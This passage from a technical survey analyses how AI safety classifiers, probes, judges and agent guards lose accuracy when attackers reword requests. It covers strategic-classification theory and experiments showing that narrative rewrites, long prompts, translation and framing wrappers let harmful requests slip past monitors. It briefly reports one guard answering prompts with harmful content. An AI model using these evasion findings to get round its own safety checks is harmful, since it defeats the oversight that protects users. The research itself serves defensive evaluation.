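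The theorems also assume that the target labels are drawn at random from $Q$. If one new request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who wants 30 harmful examples would have to label about 30,000 random requests. Developers instead get new examples from users' reports, from testers paid to attack the system, or from requests the classifier has already blocked.

Such a sample can be misleading even if every label is correct, because a sample of blocked requests contains none of the rewordings that got through. The fix is to give every request, including those the classifier allowed, a known chance of review and to weight each label by the inverse of that chance. This takes many labels, because almost all allowed requests are harmless. The sample also becomes outdated as people blocked by the updated classifier change their wording again, whereas the theorems assume that $Q$ is fixed.

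## Theory for attackers who adapt after each update

Every update to the classifier changes $Q$, so a developer who retrains on this month's rewordings gets a classifier fitted to requests that people now have a reason to stop sending. Let $Q_\theta$ be the distribution of requests and labels while a classifier with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The target distribution then depends on the classifier, and the developer needs to know what repeated retraining leads to.

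### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed spam filtering as a game in which spammers lose points for changing their emails and legitimate senders change nothing. In one version, a spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through and loses one point for each word replaced with a synonym. The spammer makes the changes that get the email past the filter for the fewest points, or leaves it alone if those changes would lose more points than they gain.

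On a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, an ordinary filter caught 80% of the unaltered spam but only 15% when the spammer used synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the changes. For each incoming email, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that the spammer would have turned into that one. It caught 66% of the altered spam, with one false positive. This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers gave the filter the spammer's exact costs and the spammer did not expect a new filter.

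In another version of the game, both sides kept adapting, but the spammer could only add words. The game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer added words typical of legitimate email, and the next filter learned that these words now occurred in spam. The spammer then switched to other words. The filter after that trained only on the latest emails, so it again treated the abandoned words as typical of legitimate email.

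A guardrail that developers retrain only on recent traffic could go through the same cycle. Once harmful senders abandon a wording, the remaining requests in that wording are mostly harmless, so the retrained classifier allows it and the harmful senders can return. Old labelled examples no longer resemble current traffic, but training on them keeps the abandoned wording blocked. It also keeps blocking harmless people who use that wording.

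### What a change costs the sender

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave this kind of game a general form. The developer publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs $+1$ for "accept" and $-1$ for "reject". A sender with input $x$ then submits the $x'$ that maximises

$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their input only if an acceptable version costs less than 2.

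Suppose that each request has a suspicion score from 0 to 10, that requests scoring 6 or more are harmful, that lowering the score by one point takes one unit of effort, and that senders will spend up to two units to get through. If the classifier blocks scores of 6 or more, harmful senders with scores between 6 and 8 can reword their requests and get through. If it blocks scores of 4 or more, harmful senders would have to lower their scores by more than 2 points, so they don't reword. Harmless senders with scores between 4 and 6 are blocked at first, but they can reword and get through. The classifier ends up making the right decision on every request, but only harmless senders have had to do extra work.

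In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) use "social burden" to mean the effort that people who deserve acceptance must make to be accepted. They prove that, within a broad class of models of behaviour, assuming perfectly rational, fully informed senders leads to the classifiers with the largest social burden. With a guardrail, the nurse from the earlier example would bear this burden if she had to rephrase her question about lethal doses because a poisoner might ask it.

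Hardt and colleagues prove that a developer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier if the costs are separable, meaning that the cost depends on a value of the new input minus a value of the original, as in the suspicion example. For general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. On fake reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach did better than a standard classifier even when there was little manipulation and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

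### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked what happens when a developer keeps retraining on whatever data the last model produced. Their theorem doesn't need a formula for the cost of changes. It needs three numbers:

- **Sensitivity** $\kappa$ limits how strongly people react. If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the distribution $Q_\theta$ changes by at most $\kappa d$. The distance between two distributions is the average distance by which one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
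- **Smoothness** $L$ limits how fast the slope of the training loss changes when the parameters or a data point change.
- **Strong convexity** $\mu$ is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere. With $\mu > 0$ there is a single best set of parameters for any fixed data.

Let $G(\theta)$ be the classifier that results from retraining on $Q_\theta$. Then for any two classifiers,

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\kappa L}{\mu}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

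If two classifiers are a distance $d$ apart, the data they produce differ by at most $\kappa d$, so the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most $L\kappa d$. If the average loss has curvature at least $\mu$, the retrained classifiers are at most $L\kappa d/\mu$ apart. When $\kappa < \mu/L$, the factor $\kappa L/\mu$ is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the two closer together. Repeated retraining then converges to one "performatively stable" classifier, which retraining on its own data leaves unchanged.

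A toy classifier with one parameter shows the effect of the factor. Let $\theta$ be its estimate of the average formality of harmful requests. Retraining sets $\theta$ to the current average, which minimises the squared loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. For this loss, $L = \mu = 1$. Harmful senders respond by writing with an average formality of $10 + \kappa\theta$, so the factor is $\kappa$. Each cell gives the classifier's estimate, followed by the average formality of the harmful requests sent in response.

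| | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, then 10 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 10 |
| After one retraining | 10, then 15 | 10, then 20 | 10, then 25 |
| After two | 15, then 17.5 | 20, then 30 | 25, then 47.5 |
| After three | 17.5, then 18.75 | 30, then 40 | 47.5, then 81.25 |

With a factor of 0.5, the gap between estimate and reality shrinks from 10 to 1.25 in three rounds, and the estimate approaches 20. With a factor of 1, the gap stays at 10 however often the developer retrains. With a factor of 1.5, it grows to almost 34 in three rounds.

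Perdomo and colleagues show that a factor of 1 or more can prevent convergence, though it does not always do so. In their simulation of a bank that retrains a model while loan applicants adjust their features, retraining converged in a few rounds for small values of $\kappa$ and did not converge for large ones. The theorem covered only the smallest value they tried, 0.01.

### A stable classifier can be a poor one

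A classifier is stable when retraining changes nothing, and this can happen at low recall. Suppose an operator blocks a wording when more than half of the requests that use it are harmful. Of 100 harmful senders, 10 use a blunt wording that no one else uses, and 90 have moved to an everyday wording that 810 harmless people also use. Only 10% of requests in the everyday wording are harmful, so the classifier allows it and blocks the blunt one. Retraining on this traffic gives the same classifier. The senders who got through have no reason to change their wording, and recall is 10%.

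Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, every stable classifier is within a distance proportional to $\kappa/\mu$ of the classifier that performs best after people react to it. In the example, that best classifier is no better than the stable one, because blocking the everyday wording would catch the 90 harmful requests but also produce 810 false positives. So when the error rate levels off after several updates, a developer can conclude only that retraining on the same kind of data has stopped helping, not that the guardrail is now good.

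### Whether rewording meets the conditions

Strong convexity holds if the developer refits only a linear last layer and adds a penalty on large weights, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their simulation. The resulting limit on the sensitivity $\kappa$ can be strict. With their penalty, $\mu$ was about 0.054 and $L$ was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for $\kappa$ below about 0.027.

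Retraining a whole neural network violates the convexity condition. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three conditions fails. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses under a modified assumption about how the distribution responds. Non-convexity may therefore be less of an obstacle than the way people react.

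The sensitivity assumption is harder to justify, because a guardrail either blocks a request or allows it. Suppose thousands of harmful senders share a wording that scores 0.49 when the threshold is 0.5. An update that raises the score to 0.51 blocks all of them, and they move to another wording together. A tiny change in the parameters has changed the distribution a lot, so no finite $\kappa$ satisfies the assumption. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example of such a jump, in which the outcome is 1 when the model's parameter is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

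Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the standard model of rational senders produces jumps at the decision boundary, because senders move exactly to the boundary or not at all. If even a small random share of people don't react strategically, the model has no stable classifier. But real data often look smoother than this model predicts. American credit scores showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for cheaper loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings showed none at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own students' marks, but the jumps disappeared after a grading reform.

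Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose that each person responds to a slightly wrong picture of the classifier, which restores stable points. This assumption fits people who reword requests on their own, since they see only whether the system refused. It fits less well once they share wordings that work, because many people then act on the same accurate information, as the teachers did.

Two further assumptions fit text badly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given classifier produces the same distribution whenever it is in use, but people learn new wordings over time even if the classifier doesn't change. Models of strategic behaviour also usually measure the effort of a change as a distance between lists of features, as *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) notes. Translating a request into another language alters every word but takes almost no effort with a translation program. Operators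 also don't know how much effort each change takes. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies learners in this position, who must rely on people's observed reactions.

### An adversary who moves only the inputs

In Liang's setting, an adversary moves the inputs while their relation to the labels stays fixed. Liang also studied how those moves affect the next round of learning. The true relation is linear, and the developer has learned it only in the directions the training data covered. The adversary moves each input step by step in the direction that raises the expected loss of the developer's model fastest.

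When the task is to predict a number, the attack helps the developer. The inputs line up with the direction in which the model is most wrong, so the new data contain exactly what it has yet to learn. With enough examples, a single training step reaches the best possible model. In classification, the inputs drift to a direction in which even the best model can only give each label a probability of one half, so further training on them gets the developer no closer to the best model.

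The two results differ because they use different losses. With squared loss, an adversary gains nothing by moving the inputs if the model is perfect. With the logistic loss common in classification, even a perfect model has high loss where the correct label is uncertain, so the adversary moves inputs there.

The bad result for classifiers may apply only partly to guardrails. It implies that adversaries would push requests towards wordings on which reviewers split evenly, and labels for those would teach the developer little. But Liang's adversary only wants a high loss, so its inputs don't need to serve any other purpose. Someone who wants restricted information needs a request that gets a useful answer, and would rather have a clearly harmful one that the classifier confidently allows. A label for such a request is very informative. The result also describes a limit after many steps, from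 particular starting positions, in a linear model. I expect real rewordings to include both clearly harmful requests and ones that divide reviewers, with the share of the latter growing as the developer closes the obvious gaps.

### How many wordings remain, and what each one costs

The wordings that get through tend to be missing from the training data, since the classifier makes most of its mistakes on wordings it has not seen. The overlap assumption then fails, and the old data are least useful until someone labels the new wording. If this happens after every update, the labeling needed to keep up depends less on the size of the old dataset than on the number $K$ of separate wordings that still work and the number $m$ of labels needed to block each one.

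Two wordings are separate if training on one doesn't close the other. If the guardrail's language model gives a Portuguese request nearly the same representation as its English original, they count as one wording. With $m = 30$ labels per wording, as in the earlier example of the formal register, closing 40 wordings takes 1,200 labels and closing 4,000 takes 120,000. If reviewers close two wordings a week while senders find three, the backlog grows by one a week, however accurate each update is.

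*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a process much like a guardrail's update cycle, in which people find the current model's mistakes and developers add them to the training data. If the learner fits all its data perfectly, it never repeats a mistake. Each classifier with an error above $\alpha$ is then wrong on more than $\alpha$ of all possible inputs, none of which an earlier classifier got wrong, so there can be at most $1/\alpha$ such classifiers, or 20 when $\alpha$ is 5%.

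If an imperfect learner leaves an error of up to 5% on the training mixture in each round, and the initial data resemble the full range of inputs, a majority vote of the first three classifiers has an error on the order of $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds may bring no improvement, because the learner can start to misclassify inputs it previously got right. Wrong labels make this worse, since a search for mistakes also collects mislabelled examples. For a guardrail, the misclassified 0.25% of possible requests can include every request that harmful senders actually use.

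*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) bounds the number of successful attacks a learner must observe when the possible changes are not known in advance. The bounds use the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks examples one at a time can force on the best learner. If a classifier is one of 1,024 possible cut-offs on a line, the adversary can force 10 mistakes, because each mistake can halve the remaining options. If the cut-off can lie anywhere on the line, the adversary can force any number of mistakes, even though the VC dimension is only 1. A small number of randomly drawn, labelled examples can therefore be enough against a fixed $Q$ but not against an attacker who chooses each request after seeing the last decision.

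### The argument that the supply runs out

The opposing argument is that senders can't reword forever. Dalvi and colleagues point out that spammers won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product, and Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that is worthless without its link. A reworded request likewise has to remain clear enough for the main model to give a useful answer. So $K$ includes only wordings that keep the aim and take less effort than the answer is worth to the sender. A developer therefore needs to close only the gaps that take little effort to exploit.

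*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) gives some experimental support for this. Over 20 rounds, crowd workers wrote 550 short texts per round to fool a language model. The share of texts that fooled the model stayed about the same when the model was fixed, and fell when the researchers updated it between rounds. But these were paid workers on a language-understanding task, with no strong reason to persist. Language models have since made rewriting much easier, so the effort of finding a wording that works may now matter more than the effort of writing it.

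An operator can estimate whether the supply of new successful rewordings is shrinking. Suppose that testers find 200 successful rewordings between two updates, reviewers sort them by form, and 30 forms occur only once. The Good–Turing formula, which estimates how much a sample has missed, then gives a chance of about 30/200, or 15%, that the next success will use an unseen form. The formula assumes that successes resemble random draws, so the estimate will be too low if a few testers keep repeating their favourite forms. If the estimate falls from one update to the next, the classifier is learning forms faster than attackers are finding new ones, but if it stays level, attackers are responding to each update by moving to forms that nobody has labelled.

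## Experiments on how much accuracy rewording costs

In theory, accuracy falls when requests take forms with few labelled examples, but the theorems don't show how much it falls for a real guardrail. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this for guardrails and related classifiers. Some changed a single sentence and others the entire source of the test data, and the losses range from nothing to 57 percentage points. The measured loss also depends on the labels. If rewording makes a request harmless, a classifier is right to allow it, but a test that keeps the old label counts this as an error.

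### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear probes, which are small classifiers that take a weighted sum of a language model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a text). The 18 public datasets used contained about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts were harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other material that a model processes) and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords.

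The ordinary test is five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the texts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, five times over. Every test text then comes from a dataset that also supplied training texts, so this measures accuracy on the source distribution $P$. Fomin compared it with a method called leave-one-dataset-out:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
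3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then pool the scores.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the chance that a harmless text outranks a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell by 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, and by 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen models. The probes on all four models had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not indicate which would lose most.

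Part of the drop may come from pooling scores across held-out datasets. A different probe scores each dataset, so if one probe scores everything higher than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own texts well. Fomin notes that the best threshold varies widely between held-out datasets. Moving the threshold would recover that part of the loss, but an operator would need labels from the new source to choose the new threshold.

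The results for single datasets are more informative because they vary widely. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It also wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another. The failures also differ between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of a set of injections against tool-using agents, while the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

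Holding out a whole dataset changes more than the wording. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, only one consists of attempts to extract a password, so holding it out removes that aim from the training data as well as its usual phrasing. The labels came with the datasets, whose creators did not share one written policy, so some of the drop in performance could be concept shift between one creator's idea of "malicious" and another's. Fomin also points out that the method does not test the classifier against people who adapt to it.

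One small related dataset can raise recall considerably. In a stricter version of the test, Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, and recall on them fell from 71% to 45%. The two datasets contain only a few hundred requests each, and about 104,000 other training texts remained.

### Dataset shortcuts

A classifier uses a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. Shortcuts are easy to learn from Fomin's collection. Six of its 17 datasets (after the merger) are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of those datasets also predicts the label. A separate probe identified which dataset a text came from with 89.1% accuracy, using the activations. In an earlier example, the harmful requests were rude and the harmless ones polite, so a classifier could rely on tone. Here it could rely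 on other features of the datasets, perhaps the layout of an email.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a model that translates activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, its retention is

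$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1. One strong feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out, so that dataset accounted for almost all of its apparent value. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

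Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts hardly separated malicious from harmless texts. The other six separated them clearly in the full collection and lost their weight only when a dataset was left out. A developer who checks whether a feature occurs more often in malicious texts would approve those six.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies:

| Remedy | Change in performance on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
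| Domain-adversarial training: train the representation until a second model cannot tell which dataset a text came from | +0.4 points, unstable between runs |
| Projection: remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Reweighting by dataset size (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 points |
| Reweighting by type of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and harmless texts | 0.0 or −0.1 points |
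| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 points |

The failure of the first remedy fits Johansson and colleagues' objection to matching distributions. If the representations of a wholly malicious dataset and a wholly harmless one matched, the error rates of any classifier using them would add up to 100% across the two datasets. Reweighting fails because no weights on the old datasets can supply examples from the missing one.

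Projecting out the directions that identify a dataset hurt performance because those directions also carry information about harm. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on one held-out set of injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4.

These results don't establish that shortcuts cause the fall, and Fomin makes no causal claim. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. The search for good remedy settings was also not exhaustive.

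### Prompts that nobody had published

Downloadable guardrails may have been trained on the public prompt collections used to test them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) therefore compared ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The new prompts were not rewordings of the public ones. Many put a request in a business or research setting and avoided openly harmful words.

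Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost the least accuracy, 6.5 points, and Young concludes that it generalises best.

The accuracies are hard to compare, though, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A program that blocks nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of about 32 points.

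Recall is a fairer measure, and Young's totals are enough to estimate it. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767. It was right on 49 of the new prompts, of which at least 39 must be harmful because only ten are harmless. That leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 harmful public prompts. The same arithmetic for four other guardrails gives:

| Guardrail | Reported fall in accuracy | Recall on public harmful prompts | Recall on new harmful prompts |
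|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The three strongest guardrails did get worse, losing somewhere between 31 and 62 points of recall. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the mix of labels explains essentially all of the fall in accuracy. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B looks stable because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. It also misclassified a third of the harmless prompts, and in 11% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes with harmful content.

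Young suggests that contamination may explain the falls in accuracy. A benchmark is contaminated when its test prompts, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then give the right label from memory, so the test again measures accuracy on $P$. This would explain why the guardrails that do best on public prompts lose the most accuracy, but so would training on other prompts in the same style. Young acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The new prompts differ from the public ones in both style and novelty. A cleaner test would use new prompts in the old style, because accuracy should fall on those if contamination is the cause, but not if unfamiliar style is.

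Fomin trained each probe without the dataset used to test it, so the probe could not have memorised the answers, although the underlying language model may have seen the texts before. Performance still fell, which is some indirect evidence that a substantial loss can occur without contamination.

The labels of the new prompts are another reason for doubt. Annotators agreed on them almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but the guardrails may follow a different policy from the annotators. In one of Young's examples, a customer with a sad story asks for a refund after the return period. A guardrail whose policy lists dangerous content would not be expected to block that request.

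Another category, "boundary cases", includes a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and one from a student preparing for a toxicology exam about the symptoms of poisoning. The guardrails allowed about 88% of the prompts labelled harmful in this category, and Young counts these as misses. As with the nurse who asks about lethal doses, the correct label can't be determined from the text alone, and many people would say the guardrails were right to allow these prompts.

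### Which shifts hurt the probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated several kinds of shift within one policy area in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to recognise because they closely resemble defensive security work and ordinary programming.

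The training data contained short attacks, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and harmless examples of both. Three kinds of attack appeared only in the tests: requests buried in very long prompts, short attacks altered with published jailbreak methods, and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a narrative. The table gives the share of attacks missed, which is one minus recall:

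| Classifier | Short attacks | Several turns | Long prompts | Published jailbreaks | Narrative rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

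The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and every other token scores −1, the average is 4.5 with 100 other tokens but almost exactly −1 with 900,000, a typical length in this test. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the amount of harmless text matters much less. It worked well on long prompts although it was trained only on short ones. Long prompts can also cause false positives, because more tokens give more chances of a high score. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in a long prompt but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

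Training directly on long prompts also worked, cutting the attention probe's miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3% at 22 times the training cost. It gave limited protection against a different shift, narrative rewordings, where the probe's miss rate fell only from 43.4% to 35.5%.

The two columns for altered short attacks show that the effect of rewording depends on the method. The selected probe missed fewer attacks after they were altered with published jailbreak methods, perhaps because those methods leave conspicuous traces. The narrative rewordings raised its miss rate from 8.6% to 42.5%, and Flash's from 8.6% to 20.7%. These rewordings could also have changed the label, as Kramár and colleagues recognise, since a rewriting model can turn a malicious request into a harmless one. They therefore had an automatic rater check that the response to the reworded request was harmful. That is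 stronger evidence than a copied label, although the rater is itself a model.

Flash made fewer errors than the selected probe on four of the nine test sets, the probe made fewer on another four, and they tied on short attacks. Flash did better on attacks over several turns and on narrative rewordings, and the probe did better on long prompts and published jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues combine all the errors into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on unrelated traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. They write that another of their probes beats all the language models, but they report its error as 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's and Pro's. The uncertainty is wide enough that these rankings could change.

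Because of the weighting, a classifier that misses 42% of narrative rewordings can still have a low overall error. Using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave the lowest overall error, lower than either classifier alone. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

### Rewording the instruction to an agent

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) changes the wording and keeps everything else fixed, which none of the experiments above does. It tests a different kind of classifier, called a step-level guard, which monitors an agent. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as sending emails or making bank transfers. The guard checks each action before the agent takes it, using the user's instruction, the agent's history and the proposed action.

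A misuse classifier decides whether a request breaks the policy, so rewording the request changes the evidence for the label. A step-level guard decides whether an agent's action is safe. In this setting the user is trusted, and the danger comes mainly from instructions hidden in material the agent reads, so the user's wording is only background. In about 60% of the steps, the history or the agent's current reasoning also contained most of the important words of the user's instruction.

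Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 labelled steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from 58 user instructions. They rewrote each instruction six ways in English: one version with typing errors, four in styles produced by a language model, and one paraphrased by a person. They also translated it into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The action, history and label stayed byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain a change in the verdict.

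A guard can also change its verdict by chance, so the study included a placebo that altered only some spaces. It then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the placebo, which was 12.7% for one large open model.

Across 19 guards, English rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. Guards built for agents changed their verdicts more often, with ShieldAgent 3.5 points above the placebo. Translation had a larger effect. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average increase over the placebo rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, a figure that includes the placebo rate.

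The effect on errors varied by model. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps, by up to 5.0 points. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost a significant amount of recall, up to 7.4 points. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of safe steps in English but fewer in every other language, so some of its changed verdicts corrected errors.

The accuracy of the strongest guards barely changed. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in recall or false-positive rate in the three languages tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed none in any of the five. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the instruction from the input, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so it evidently based its verdicts on the action and the history. Its stability on this benchmark is no evidence that it would recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar words,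 because it could reach its verdicts without the words that changed.

Some failures are also much larger than the averages suggest. TS-Guard, another purpose-built guard, blocked 12% of the steps for one hotel-search instruction in English and 92% after its translation into Turkish. The study used only 58 instructions, so a few such cases can change the result, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

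Nearly all the rewordings kept their original meaning. Two language models compared them with the originals, and a person read every English, German, French and Turkish version. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on the models and back-translation for those languages. They repaired four Amharic versions, one of which had changed "both lunch and dinner" to "lunch or dinner".

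### Changing only the text around an answer

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to safety judges, which decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request is unsafe. Researchers use these judges to calculate attack success rates. The test set had 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public benchmark. Zhou and colleagues placed one of nine fixed texts, which they call wrappers, before or after each reply. The reply itself stayed the same, so a judge that changed a correct verdict made an error.

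Some wrappers only changed the tone, for example with a disclaimer or moral commentary. Others also added a claim that a reader could dispute. A flip is a correct verdict that became wrong after the wrapper:

| Judge | Flips, tone-only wrappers | Flips, claim-adding wrappers | Worst single wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a general rubric | 2.1% | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.7% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
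| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.35% | 0.45% | 1.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed on 0.5% of replies when the text was identical, so the effect is well above random variation. The worst wrapper for GPT-4o-mini was not the worst for Llama Guard 4. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI classifier that reasons before it answers, every change was within the model's random variation of 1.5%. Tone can also make a judge stricter. One moralising text led Llama Guard 4 to mark as unsafe 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed.

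A shorter rubric, which told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, cut the worst figure from 19.9% to 1.7%. The replies and the model were the same, so the model could evidently recognise the harmful content but gave more weight to the framing under the original rubric. This resembles the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that a network can represent the right feature while its last layer gives too much weight to the wrong one.

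The errors are systematic, since repeating each judgement three times and taking the majority reduced GPT-4o-mini's figure only to 18.2%. They also lower measured attack success rates. If an attack succeeds in 50% of attempts and every reply carries this wrapper, the measured rate would be about 40% with a judge that loses a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts.

People checked these labels more directly than those in the other studies. Two annotators, one of them independent of the paper, examined a sample that included 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten were replies that contained harmful content but that the benchmark had mislabelled as refusals, an error the wrappers did not cause.

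### Comparing the losses

| Study | What changed | Loss | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | The English wording of an agent's instruction | At most 1.4 points more changed verdicts than the placebo, for general guards | Two models, and a person who read every rewording |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text around an unchanged reply | About 2% of verdicts for tone, up to 19.9% for added claims | Two annotators, on a sample |
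| Fomin | The whole dataset, sometimes including the type of attack | 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC | The datasets' own labels |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attacks rewritten as narratives | Misses up from 8.6% to 42.5% (selected probe) or 20.7% (Flash) | A model checked that the response was harmful |
| Young | New prompts in other styles | Up to about 60 points of recall | Annotators agreed, but some labels are doubtful |

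The losses are in different units and come from different models, so a ratio between two rows would mean little. Still, ordinary paraphrase and changes of tone generally cause small losses, while unfamiliar datasets and prompts cause large ones.

Part of the reason may be distance from the training data. A polite version of an ordinary English sentence still resembles many sentences the classifier has seen, but a dataset with its own layout and kinds of attack may resemble none of them. The small accuracy losses from paraphrase were also measured on changes to background text and tone. In the only one of these studies that disguised harmful requests, the selected probe's miss rate rose from about one in twelve to two in five. The first two rows therefore don't show that a misuse classifier can cope with reworded requests.

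Changed labels probably can't account for the largest losses. If the selected Gemini probe still missed 8.6% of the truly harmful narrative rewordings, and the rest of its apparent misses were harmless requests it had rightly allowed, then 37% of the rewordings would have to be harmless, even though a rater had checked each one. The same explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall on Young's new prompts would require 60% to 68% of the prompts labelled harmful to be harmless. Some of those prompts do look harmless, but probably not that many. Making this estimate for Fomin's results would require relabelling the datasets under a single policy.

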